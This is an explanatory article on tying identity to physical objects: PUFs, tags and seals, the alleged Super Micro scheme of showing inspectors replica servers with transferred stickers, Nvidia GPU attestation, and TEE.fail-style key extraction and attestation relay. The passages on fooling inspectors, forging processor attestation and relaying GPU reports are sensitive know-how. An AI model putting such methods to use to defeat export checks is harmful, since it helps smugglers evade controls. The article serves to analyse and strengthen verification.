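# Physical unclonable functions, tags and tamper-evident seals: tying an identity to a physical object

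## What it takes to tie an identity to an object

Physical unclonable functions, tags and tamper-evident seals are devices that tie an identity to one physical object, such as a chip, a shipping container or a missile. People use them when a name or number is not enough. For example, an inspector may need to confirm that a certain AI accelerator (a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models) is in a certain rack. She sends a question over the network and gets a reply with a valid digital signature. The signature leaves little doubt that the right key produced the reply, but it does not show that the chip in front of her holds that key. The chip with the key could be in another building, or someone could have extracted the key and loaded it into a different machine.

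### The terms

A *tag* is a feature that identifies one object. It may be added, like the number plate on a car, or already present, like the grain in a plank. In arms control, tags make it easier to check a limit on the number of weapons. *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements* (Fetter and Garwin, 1989) observes that a complete ban is simple to check because one sighting of a banned weapon is clear evidence of a violation. Under a limit of several thousand, one sighting is not enough, because the weapon may be a permitted one. If every permitted weapon has a tag, the limit becomes a ban on untagged ones. *Tags* (Fetter and Garwin, 1990) proposed this for a European treaty that might cover more than 140,000 items in 21 countries.

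A *seal* is a device meant to leave lasting evidence that someone opened something, such as the tamper-evident packaging on a bottle of painkillers. Unlike a lock, it does not have to resist opening. Someone has to inspect it, because it does not send an immediate alert as a burglar alarm does.

A *physical unclonable function*, or PUF, is a physical structure whose random manufacturing variation gives repeatable responses that are hard to reproduce in another object. The stimulus applied to it is called the *challenge*, and the resulting measurement is the *response*. Two chips made from the same design differ slightly in the speed of their circuits, and even the original manufacturer could not make a matching pair without much finer control of the process, according to Herder, Yu and colleagues in *Physical Unclonable Functions and Applications*. "Unclonable" therefore means that copying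 is too expensive or too difficult with known manufacturing techniques, not that it is physically impossible.

A *private key* is a long secret number stored in a device. A copy works as well as the original, so the key identifies the device only as long as the device keeps it secret. In *PUFs at a Glance*, Rührmair and Holcomb (2014) list the ways attackers can extract keys: physical intrusion into the chip, side channels such as its power consumption, and software attacks.

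A *signature* is a number that a device computes from a message and its private key. Anyone who has the matching public key can check that the message and signature belong together. The check succeeds wherever the computation took place.

*Attestation* is a signed statement by a device about its identity and the software it runs. The device signs it with a private key called the *attestation key*. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) calls the device an "attester". The attester produces evidence, and a "verifier" appraises it against a policy.

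Tags and seals need each other's properties. Suppose a container carries a plain wire seal, identical to thousands of others. A thief can cut it, empty the container and fit a new seal from the same box, and the inspector will find an intact seal. A serial number makes the swap noticeable, and a fingerprint that is hard to copy does so more reliably. A tag also needs to show tampering, because an unforgeable label that peels off in one piece will identify whatever the thief sticks it to next. Johnston and Garcia, who worked in a Los Alamos National Laboratory team that broke such devices, call this "lifting" a tag in *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals*. They concluded that a security tag must be able to detect tampering and that a seal must have some unique, tag-like characteristic. In *Nuclear Safeguards & Security*, Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2005)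 rated bar codes and radio tags as usually easy to lift and to counterfeit. They attributed the problem to confusing security with inventory, which is meant for finding one's own property and assumes that nobody is trying to cheat.

### Counterfeit, transfer and relay

To *counterfeit* an identifier is to copy it. For example, a car thief can order plates with the number of another car of the same model and colour, and a roadside camera won't detect the fraud. A counterfeit private key is a copy of the number. A counterfeit PUF could be a second structure with the same responses, but if the inspector sees only the data, a small computer that stores the responses works just as well.

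*Transfer* means moving the real identifier to another object. The thief unscrews a genuine plate and fits it to a different car, and examining the plate in a laboratory won't expose the fraud because the plate is genuine. Herder and colleagues raise the same objection to an early PUF, a separate token that scatters laser light. Someone could detach it from processor A and connect it to processor B, which could then pass as A. Their remedy is to build the PUF into the same silicon as the circuit it identifies. Someone can still move the chip from one server to another, and whether that is fraud depends on whether the identity was supposed to belong to the chip or to the server.

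*Relay* means passing on answers from an object that is elsewhere. Many cars unlock when the key fob answers a radio signal. Two thieves with a radio link can open such a car by passing its signal to a fob inside the owner's house and passing the reply back. In the inspector's case, a machine with no key forwards her question to the real chip in another city. Including a fresh random number in the question rules out a recorded answer but not a relay, since the real chip answers live. Timing the reply limits the chip's distance only roughly. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that takes one millisecond could come from a chip up to 150 kilometres away. A PUF read over a wire is as vulnerable to relay as a stored key. The inspector is better protected if she measures the object itself with her own instrument.

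### Enrolment and the threshold

A reading can identify an object only if there is an earlier reading to compare it with. *Enrolment* is the first trusted reading of an object, stored for this comparison. Later readings never match it exactly. Temperature and supply voltage change how a circuit behaves, and *Introduction to Physically Unclonable Fuctions* (2024) calls for measurements under different ambient conditions for that reason. The inspector therefore measures how close the two readings are. For strings of bits, the usual measure is the Hamming distance, the number of positions in which the two strings differ. She sets a threshold and accepts the object if the distance does not exceed it.

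*Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (ISO/IEC, 2020), an international standard for PUFs, defines the *false acceptance rate* as the probability that readings of two different objects differ by no more than the threshold. The *false rejection rate* is the probability that two readings of the same object differ by more than the threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the false rejection rate but raises the false acceptance rate.

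Suppose a response has 256 independent bits. On average, two readings of the same object differ in 10% of them, and readings of different objects differ in 50%, as unrelated coin tosses would. The number of differing bits then has a mean of 256*p* and a standard deviation of √(256 × *p* × (1 − *p*)), where *p*, the probability that a bit differs, is 0.1 for the same object and 0.5 for different objects. The threshold in this example is 64 differing bits.

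| | Same object | Different objects |
|---|---|---|
| Mean number of differing bits | 25.6 | 128 |
| Standard deviation | 4.8 | 8 |
| Position of the threshold | 8 standard deviations above the mean | 8 standard deviations below the mean |
| Probability of error | false rejection, about 1.5 × 10⁻¹² | false acceptance, about 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

The percentages are realistic. Herder and colleagues report that, for a PUF on a radio-tag chip, about 10% of the bits in its 256-bit responses differed between readings of the same chip, and about half differed between chips.

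The margin shrinks quickly as noise grows. If heat raises the same-object figure from 10% to 20%, the mean rises to 51 bits, only two standard deviations below the threshold, and the inspector rejects about one genuine object in fifty. The tolerance for noise also lets imperfect copies through. A copy that gets 80% of the bits right will also differ in about 51 places, so it will pass about 98 times in 100. The tiny false acceptance rate in the table doesn't cover such forgeries, because it is the chance that a random other object matches.

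The right threshold depends on how much harm each error does. Johnston and Garcia consider missed tampering and false alarms about equally undesirable for most uses of seals, since an inspector's false report of tampering can have serious consequences. They make exceptions for goods cheap enough to throw away on suspicion and for cases where a laboratory can settle the matter afterwards.

The example depends heavily on the bits being independent. Suppose the 256 bits are 32 bits, each repeated eight times. Different objects still differ in half their bits on average, so a test that checks only the average doesn't detect the repetition. But the standard deviation grows from 8 bits to about 23, which puts the threshold 2.8 standard deviations from the mean, and roughly one wrong object in 290 is accepted.

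Correlation on this scale occurs in practice. *How Iris Recognition Works* (Daugman, 2004) describes a system that computes 2,048 bits from an image of the human iris, a natural tag matched by the same rule. If the bits were all independent, the share of differing bits between two eyes would have a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points. Across 9.1 million comparisons of different eyes, the standard deviation was nearly three times that, and the distribution matched that of 249 independent coin tosses, about an eighth of the number of bits. This was still enough to tell irises apart: Daugman put the chance that two different irises disagree in no more than 30% of their bits at 1 in 10 billion. He calculated that figure from the measured spread, so a PUF maker who only counts output bits cannot justify a similar one.

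### Strong and weak PUFs

A *strong PUF* has too many challenges for anyone to record them all. Rührmair and Holcomb illustrate its use with a bank card. Before issuing the card, the bank applies many random challenges to the card's PUF and keeps the challenge-response pairs in a secret list. When the customer uses a cash machine, the bank sends a few challenges from the list, checks the card's responses against the recorded ones, and deletes those pairs so that an eavesdropper cannot reuse them. The card needs no cryptographic circuitry, and the bank can tolerate a few wrong bits. Because each use shortens the list, the bank must record enough pairs at the start or collect new ones later over a secure connection.

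How many challenges are too many for a thief to record depends on how fast the thief can read them. The makers of the first optical PUF estimated that it had around 10¹⁰ independent challenge-response pairs, which someone could collect in about four months at a thousand readings a second. Reading every response from a PUF with 64-bit challenges would take more than 500,000 years, even at a million readings a second. But a large number of challenges doesn't protect a PUF if its responses follow a pattern that lets a thief calculate the rest from a modest sample.

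A *weak PUF* has only one or a few challenges, and a chip uses its response to derive a secret key. The response must never leave the chip, because any device that has it can pose as the original. Every bit of the key must also be correct, so the chip has to correct the noise in the response internally. Usually, the manufacturer must learn the key during a secure set-up, and after that the response must be inaccessible even to someone who has the chip. Rührmair and Holcomb remark that these two assumptions are in tension and that researchers have seldom questioned them.

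With a weak PUF, the inspector still receives a signature or similar code computed from a key. The key is harder to steal because it exists in digital form only while the chip has power. Relay attacks work just as well as they did without the PUF.

"Weak" refers to the number of challenges a PUF accepts, not how secure it is. ISO/IEC has deprecated "weak" and "strong" in favour of "confined" and "extensive", though it acknowledges that the scientific literature uses the old terms.

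### What else the inspector has to trust

Even with a perfect PUF or tag, the inspector has to trust more than the object, including the instrument that reads it. An instrument that displays "match" for any object defeats every tag, and treaty inspectors work in places where such a substitution is a real worry. Johnston and colleagues point out that treaty monitoring reverses the usual security situation, because the adversary owns the building, has a state's resources and can use the facility's own staff, while the inspectors are absent most of the time and have had to negotiate the details of their methods with the other side.

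The stored readings need protection too, but not always the same kind. The bank must keep its list secret, since a thief who has it can answer the challenges without the card. Secrecy matters less for a tag that nobody can reproduce even from a picture of it. That was the assumption behind a Cold War proposal, described by Herder and colleagues, to identify nuclear weapons by coatings of reflective particles. There the danger is alteration, because anyone who could replace the stored picture could make a different weapon pass as genuine.

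The identification also depends on whoever attached the device. If a technician glues a tag to the wrong server, by mistake or for money, every later reading will match the incorrect record. Johnston and Garcia hold that a tag or seal is no better than its "use protocol", which covers everything from purchase, shipping and storage to installation, inspection and the training of the people involved.

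A correct count of genuine tags may not be enough either. *A Fresh Look at the Buddy-Tag Concept* (Glaser, DeLand and colleagues, 2016) studies a tag that stays near a nuclear warhead instead of on it, so that inspectors can count tags without approaching the weapons. A host who replaced real warheads with mock-ups could still show the right number of genuine tags, and the designers acknowledge that the basic version does not detect this.

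## Serial-number stickers on AI servers: the Super Micro case

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three men linked to Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds AI servers, with sending restricted machines to China and showing inspectors thousands of non-working replicas in their place. The prosecutors allege that two men used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers before one inspection. The alleged fraud is much like the one that the designers of the warhead tag could not rule out.

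One of the three defendants has since pleaded guilty. No jury has heard the evidence, and the details of the scheme remain allegations.

### The alleged scheme

Exporters need a licence from the US Department of Commerce to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to China or Hong Kong. In *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, summarised the case against three men who allegedly had no such licence. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Super Micro and was a senior vice president and board member. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

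Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, called "Company-1" in the court papers, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of these servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and then delivered them to Company-1. A logistics company repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The defendants and Company-1 allegedly produced false records showing Company-1 as the final user to get the orders approved within Super Micro.

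Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone, and the prosecutors' press release gives no amount for the diversion over any other period. News reports often treat the value of all the purchases as the value of the smuggled servers. For example, Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, writes of a conspiracy to divert about $2.5 billion of technology.

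### The manufacturer's audit of August 2025

As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's export-compliance team put holds on shipments and began audits. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, an article based on the indictment, the defendants Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds. Chang also allegedly arranged with Company-1's executives to manage access during audits, arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

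For the August audit, the defendants allegedly filled a rented warehouse with replicas after the real servers had left for China. Fortune (2026) reports that the group allegedly assembled a team on site to set up the fake servers and arranged its meals. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers and that one auditor was allegedly staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia.

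The count may have been accurate, in that 2,107 objects that looked like servers stood in the warehouse. But it didn't show whether any of them was a server that Super Micro had sold to Company-1, and according to the prosecutors, none was.

### The Commerce Department check of December 2025

Four months later, the Commerce Department carried out a "post-shipment verification", a visit to confirm that exported goods are at the location listed in the exporter's paperwork. The defendants allegedly reused some of the replicas, this time in a warehouse that Company-1 rented.

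EconoTimes dates the preparations to 18 December 2025, the day before the inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker at work. According to the prosecutors, the two men unboxed replicas, used the hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers, and packed the replicas into Super Micro's own boxes. They also used it to remove and attach labels and stickers on the outside of the boxes. Sun then allegedly answered the inspectors' questions while posing as an assistant at a law firm representing the buyer. *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, in The Indian Express, adds that he allegedly made false statements to a Commerce Department officer.

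In the company's own audit, an insider could allegedly influence who came and what that person saw. But nobody has alleged that the defendants chose the Commerce officer, so the props and the person answering questions had to be convincing. The prosecutors' press release describes an attempt to pass the December inspection but gives no result, so it is unclear whether the stickers fooled the officer. The August audit is better evidence that replicas could pass, because the compliance team counted and recorded them as servers.

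### The defendants

**Sun** first pleaded not guilty, at a hearing on 1 April 2026, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty to smuggling billions of dollars*. Constantin's article of 10 October, which cites Bloomberg and Reuters, reports that he changed his plea to guilty in Manhattan federal court on Thursday 8 October. EconoTimes refers to a plea agreement of 12 November, but that cannot be the date of the plea, which had been reported a month earlier. Sun pleaded guilty to the three conspiracy counts in the March indictment (violating export controls, smuggling and defrauding the United States) and to a fourth, conspiracy to obstruct justice. EconoTimes reports that he is under home detention in New York, must give information and testimony if prosecutors ask for it, and is due to be sentenced on 8 September 2027.

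Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). He is free on a $5 million bond and has left the company's board. Tom's Hardware reported a trial date of 2 November 2026, but EconoTimes reported in December that his next court date was 3 May 2027.

**Chang** has not appeared in court. Prosecutors say that he lives in Taiwan and is still at large.

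Super Micro is not a defendant. It presents itself as a victim of the scheme and said in August 2026 that its current senior leaders had not known about it.

In his plea, Sun admitted to a conspiracy to get around the export controls, which makes the case stronger than an untested indictment. His admission does not establish what Liaw or Chang did, and reports of the plea do not make clear how much he admitted about the replicas and their stickers.

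### Why the stickers were a weak tag

A serial-number sticker is a tag held on by glue, so it is easy to transfer. In the Super Micro case, the transfer allegedly took a household appliance costing a few tens of dollars.

Prosecutors did not say in their press release where the stickers came from. Sun and the other broker may have transferred genuine stickers from the real servers, or someone may have printed counterfeits. An inspector who compares stickers with a list of serial numbers would find a match in either case. A label that tears when peeled would have made transfer harder, although adhesive seals have often done badly in tests. It would not have prevented counterfeiting.

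The replicas' only purpose was to keep the records showing the servers in Southeast Asia so that the real machines could go elsewhere, whereas a car thief transfers a number plate to drive the car that receives it. A replica therefore only had to pass inspection. The alleged preparations involved casings, boxes, labels and a plausible number of machines, all of which someone can check by walking through a warehouse. Treating such a check as protection against diversion confuses inventory with security, a mistake that Johnston and colleagues had described two decades earlier.

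Prosecutors in Houston have described a scheme that used false labels to disguise restricted chips, the opposite of the Super Micro case, where the label was meant to make something else look like a restricted server. Both frauds depend on an official who goes by the label. According to *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, a release published by EIN Presswire, workers for a New York businessman, Fanyue Gong, allegedly removed Nvidia's labels from genuine chips and replaced them with the name of a nonexistent company, SANDKYAN. An undercover agent watched the relabelling in a New Jersey warehouse on 12 May 2025, and agents seized more than $30 million worth of equipment the next day, as Covering Katy News reported in *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. Gong and another man, Benlin Yuan, faced charges when prosecutors announced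 the case. A third man, Alan Hao Hsu, had already pleaded guilty over a separate scheme to export at least $160 million worth of chips.

### Switching on a few machines

The simplest way to expose the replicas would have been to plug one in, since prosecutors describe them as non-working. If every server in the warehouse was a replica, testing any one of them would have been enough.

Other simple checks are easier to beat than switching the server on. An inspector could weigh the box, but the forger can add ballast. She could open the casing, which would expose an empty shell but perhaps not one filled with scrap circuit boards. To pass when switched on, a replica has to contain a working computer, which raises the cost of each one.

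An inspector does not need to test every machine to catch a large diversion, even if the host mixes real servers with replicas. If one in ten of 2,107 servers is a replica, switching on 29 machines chosen at random gives her about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only one in a hundred is a replica, she needs to switch on about 280 for the same chance, but the host has then diverted only 21 servers. In a separate case in Taiwan, EconoTimes reports, prosecutors allege that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips entered China. Nobody has alleged that replicas took their place, but if they had, testing five servers at random would have found at least one replica almost 99 times in 100.

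The calculation assumes that the inspector picks the machines herself. If the host picks the five servers for testing, he will pick ones that work, and the size of the sample no longer matters. The alleged management of access in the August audit was therefore as important as the replicas. Testing may also be difficult on site, because AI servers need far more electricity than an ordinary wall socket supplies and a warehouse for boxed goods may have no suitable connection. The inspector would then have to bring a power supply or send the chosen machines somewhere with a suitable connection. That expense seems modest for goods worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

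### Frauds that would survive the test

A more careful forger could put a cheap computer behind the front panel to run the fans and display the expected model name and serial number, which are only text on a screen. To detect this, the inspector can unplug the network cable and give the machine a calculation that only a full set of AI accelerators could finish in the time allowed. The cheap computer would fail this test unless a hidden radio link passed the calculation to real accelerators elsewhere.

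Borrowed servers are harder to detect. Company-1 could have rented genuine machines of the right model for a day and put its own stickers on them. They would pass any performance test because they are real. To catch this, the inspector needs an identity that comes from inside the machine and that the host cannot rewrite.

| What stands in the warehouse | Count boxes and read stickers | Switch on a random sample | Set a hard calculation, offline |
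|---|---|---|---|
| Non-working replica | passes | fails | fails |
| Replica with a cheap computer inside | passes | may pass | fails |
| Borrowed server of the same model | passes | passes | passes |
| The right server, which leaves the next day | passes | passes | passes |

The last row concerns timing. Every check in the table applies only to the day of the visit, and the $510 million worth of servers allegedly went to China within a few weeks. Annual inspections leave plenty of time for that. Seals on the racks could show that someone had removed a server, but only if an inspector came back to check them. More frequent visits shorten the gap but add travel and staff costs that grow with the number of sites.

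In some cases the servers don't have to move. *The Other Nvidia Romance With an Executive at a Company*, in Hindustan Times, reports that a network of Nvidia's partners set up data centres in countries such as Malaysia that customers, including the Chinese company Alibaba, could use remotely. An inspector there would find every machine in place and working, with the right serial number, but could not tell from this who was using it.

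A dishonest auditor can defeat the checks in every column of the table by writing "passes" without switching on anything. The compliance team can reduce that risk by choosing the auditor at random or by sending two who do not know each other. The chip could also sign an answer to a fresh question and send it straight to the team's office, so that an auditor's false report alone would not be enough. This is part of the appeal of remote chip checks, the subject of the Chip Security Act, though they make the inspector dependent on a secret key inside the chip.

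## Signing keys inside AI chips: what attestation shows

Nvidia already builds a secret signing key into each of its recent data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common kind of AI accelerator). The key is part of a feature called confidential computing, meant for customers who rent machines from a cloud company and don't want that company to read their data. Before sending anything secret, the customer asks the GPU for proof of what it is and what software it runs, in case the machine is fake or altered. An export inspector could ask for the same proof, but her worry is that the machine is in the wrong country.

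### The exchange between GPU and verifier

Nvidia burns a unique private key into the fuses of every H100 GPU at the factory, according to Edgeless Systems' *Nvidia Hopper H100*. Fuses are tiny links in the chip that the factory can set only once. Nvidia then uses its own key to sign a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine GPU. *BOLT* (2025) describes this as the general pattern for accelerators.

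Each time the GPU starts, a part of the chip called the root of trust checks the GPU's firmware, the low-level software that controls it. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that the GPU runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed. The GPU also records *measurements* of its firmware and settings. A measurement is a hash, a short number that changes if even one bit of the measured data changes. The H100 has room for 64 measurements, which cover the settings that matter most for security because measuring the chip's entire state would be impractical.

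The verifier, which is usually a program, then does the following. A developer lists much the same steps on Nvidia's forum, in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*

1. It sends the GPU a fresh random number.
2. It receives a report containing the measurements, which the GPU has signed together with the random number.
3. It checks that the GPU's certificate leads back to Nvidia and asks an Nvidia server whether the company has revoked it.
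4. It checks the signature against the certificate, and checks that the random number is the one it sent.
5. It compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia publishes for each release of the GPU's driver and start-up firmware.

The reference values also need protection, since anyone who could replace them could make altered firmware look correct. Nvidia signs them, and Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists a result for whether their signing certificate is good, revoked or unknown. Another random number, sent with the certificate status query, guards against someone replaying an old "good" result after Nvidia has revoked the certificate.

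### What a valid answer proves

If every check passes, something holding a private key certified by Nvidia signed the random number after the verifier sent it. If the key has never left its chip, the signer is one particular GPU, and the measurements show that it was running Nvidia's firmware in the expected configuration.

Attestation shows much more than a sticker can. The non-working replicas in the Super Micro case had nothing that could sign. Servers borrowed from another company for the day would sign correctly but under the wrong identities, so an inspector with a list of the GPUs the buyer had ordered would notice the substitution.

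The GPU's attestation response doesn't include its location, its owner or the purpose of its work. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up. That suits a customer who is about to send data, but an inspector would have to repeat it.

### Keys recovered from server processors

Confidential computing on an Nvidia GPU also relies on the server's main processor, made by Intel or AMD. This processor maintains a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a protected area that the machine's owner should not be able to read even with full control of the operating system. The processor has its own keys and attests in much the same way as the GPU. Since 2025, several research teams have recovered these keys or other secrets from TEEs.

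Researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small company disclosed an attack called TEE.fail on 28 October 2025. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team placed a device called an interposer between a memory module and its socket to observe the encrypted data passing through. The processor's encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. An observer who can't decrypt the data can therefore still see when it repeats, and the team worked out a secret key from such repetitions.

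The key they obtained is the one an Intel processor uses to certify its attestation keys. With it they could sign reports about software that had never run in a protected area. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, in one test they forged a report with nonsensical measurements, and it passed at Intel's highest trust level. The paper gives the time needed as about 15 minutes.

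The equipment cost less than $1,000, and much of it was second-hand. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000, and companies that relied on TEEs had often argued that physical attacks needed expensive laboratories. The attacker must also control the operating system, as Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) points out. That is a serious obstacle for a thief who sneaks into a data centre, but a smuggler who owns the server already controls its operating system.

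*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports another attack, which used software alone to extract the secret from which an older AMD processor derives its attestation key.

| Attack | Access | Processors named in the reports |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap and Battering RAM (2025) | Interposer on DDR4, an older type of memory | Intel Xeon, 3rd generation |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Interposer on DDR5, the newer type | Intel Xeon, 4th and 5th generation, and Xeon 6; AMD EPYC, Zen 5 generation |
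| *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) | Software only | AMD EPYC, Milan generation |

### What this meant for GPU attestation

Chuang and colleagues got past Nvidia's attestation by relaying an attestation from a GPU in a different computer as if the GPU were their own, then ran their workload without any TEE protection. They do not report extracting a key from an Nvidia GPU. Their method of extracting keys would be hard to apply to an H100, whose memory is in the same package as the processor, with no socket for an interposer.

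The relay worked because the GPU's report doesn't identify the server the GPU is plugged into. Normally, software in the main processor's protected area sets up an encrypted connection to the GPU and collects the report over it. The main processor attests to this software, so the customer trusts that it is connected to a local GPU. Once an attacker can forge the processor's attestation, nothing ties the GPU's report to the machine that presents it.

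Checking both reports together isn't enough to fix this. Intel (2026) offers a service that verifies a server's main processor and its H100 or B200 GPUs in one procedure. An attacker who holds the processor's key can forge the processor's report and pair it with a genuine report from a GPU elsewhere.

A verifier that accepts any certified processor is the weakest, because one stolen key lets any number of machines pass. If the verifier has a list of the processors it expects, an attacker has to steal a separate key for each one. At 15 minutes per key, stealing one from each of the 2,107 servers in the Super Micro audit would take about 22 days of continuous work at a single bench. The work would be tedious but would cost little compared with the value of the servers.

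### The vendors' replies

Both processor makers responded on the day of the disclosure. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms which processors are affected and repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope, meaning Intel doesn't promise to resist them. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and says AMD plans no mitigations.

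Nvidia's position is less clear. Wombatech reports that all three companies exclude physical attacks, but Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper, which Nvidia last updated two months before the disclosure, excludes only "sophisticated" ones. It lists protection against "basic physical attacks", such as interposers on memory, as a goal. According to the white paper, Nvidia relies on the processor makers' encryption to protect data in the server's main memory, so its goal depends on a protection that Intel and AMD do not promise.

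According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update, so a repair would require new hardware. An earlier Intel design for personal computers varied the encryption with every write, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. The server version dropped this variation to protect up to a terabyte. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is not realistic as of 2026.

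The exclusion is reasonable for these products' intended customers. A large cloud company guards its buildings, and it would lose a great deal if customers caught its staff wiring devices into servers. Export enforcers can't rely on these safeguards, because the suspect may own both the servers and the building.

### A genuine chip in altered surroundings

An inspector can also draw the wrong conclusion from a GPU's attestation when the key is safe inside the chip. The measurements describe the GPU's firmware and settings, and they stay the same if someone changes the circuit board, the cables or the room around it. In the TEE.fail work, the machine under attack kept its fully trusted status with an interposer in its memory socket. A GPU moved from a server in Malaysia to one in China also keeps its key and can produce the same valid responses. Enclosures that detect when they are opened,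 which a later section covers, are meant to extend protection from the chip to its surroundings.

### A certificate for a key that is in no chip

Every check in the procedure depends on Nvidia's certificates. If someone generated a key on an ordinary laptop and got Nvidia's certificate system to certify it as a GPU's key, the laptop could produce reports that pass. A dishonest employee, a hacker or a government with power over the company might be able to get such a certificate.

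Bellemare (2024), in *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs*, says that a user of such hardware has to trust that the maker built the chip as it claims, that nobody learned the key during manufacture, and that nobody with the chip in hand can extract the key cheaply. He suggests using a PUF to generate the key, so that the factory never needs to know it. This would deal with leaks in the factory but not with false certificates, because a dishonest maker could certify some other key.

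How much this matters depends on who is checking. The US Commerce Department may be content to rely on an American company's certificates when it looks for smuggled chips, but a Chinese inspector checking American data centres under a treaty would have good reason not to. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) name untrusted suppliers as a severe security challenge for verification that relies on features built into chips, and add that insecure chips may have to be replaced.

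### Measuring distance by response time

Attestation doesn't give a location, but the inspector can time the answer to check how far away the responder could be, as she might to limit a relay. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the responder within 1,000 kilometres. The responder can't seem closer than it is, because it can't make the signal travel faster, though it can seem farther away by delaying its answer. Radio signals through air travel 50% faster than light in fibre, so the limit rises to 1,500 kilometres if the inspector suspects a radio link.

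This can work well over long distances. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a signal sent from Singapore by fibre needs at least 26 milliseconds to get there and back. A data centre across the strait in Malaysia could answer in a few milliseconds, so a limit of 10 milliseconds would easily separate the two.

The method is much less useful near a border. Hanoi is only about 150 kilometres from China, so a server there would have to reject any answer that takes longer than 1.5 milliseconds to rule out a chip on the other side. Cables rarely run straight, and network equipment adds delays, so many chips on the Vietnamese side would also fail. The inspector has to trade false rejections against false acceptances, as she does when setting the threshold for a PUF.

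The time the chip takes to sign also weakens the limit. Suppose a GPU takes 8 milliseconds to sign and the inspector allows 10 in total. A genuine GPU can then be at most 200 kilometres away by fibre. But a faster computer with a copy of the key might sign in a tenth of a millisecond, so it could be up to 990 kilometres away.

The limit applies to whichever device answers, which may not be the chip. If the inspector times a simple network signal and collects the GPU's signature separately, a smuggler can leave a cheap computer in Malaysia to answer the signal while the GPU signs from China. The inspector can prevent this by sending a random number and timing the signed answer. The computer in Malaysia would then have to forward the number to China and wait for the signature, and the delay would reveal the relay. But if the smuggler has extracted the key, that computer can sign the number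 itself and avoid the delay. A timed signature therefore shows roughly where the key is, and it locates the chip only if the key is still inside it.

### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, introduced in December 2025 and generally released in May 2026, is mainly a tool for data-centre operators to monitor GPU temperature, power use and faults. It also uses data from the GPUs and network delays to estimate where the GPUs are, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the time a chip took to communicate with Nvidia's servers was enough to estimate which country it was in.

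The customer installs the program that collects the data. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes it as open-source software that only reads information from the GPU and sends it to an Nvidia cloud service. On the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, it also includes cryptographic attestation. A dishonest customer could alter the program, so the inspector can put more weight on data that the GPU has signed. Nvidia has not disclosed how it will verify location during audits, so it is unclear whether the GPU signs the responses that the company times.

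Participation was voluntary at first. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, judged the software unlikely to do much against smuggling, since operators could decline to use it. By early November 2026, Nvidia required cloud companies in Southeast Asia to use the software if they wanted to become official partners. On 30 November it announced the same requirement for all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs and that Nvidia will also make physical inspections after delivery. Nvidia has not announced any penalties for refusing.

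The requirement weakens Jacobs's objection, but a smuggler can still switch the program off. A GPU smuggled to China would then most likely stop reporting, but so does one that is broken, in storage or waiting for a power connection. An inspector therefore still has to go back to the warehouse to look for the GPUs that have stopped reporting, though the list is much shorter.

### Lists of inspected machines

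Another approach is to record which chips are in a trusted building and accept attestations only from those. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects began to introduce such lists after TEE.fail. An attacker can still extract the key from a chip he owns, but that chip isn't on the list. To extract the key from a listed chip, he would have to get an interposer into a guarded data centre.

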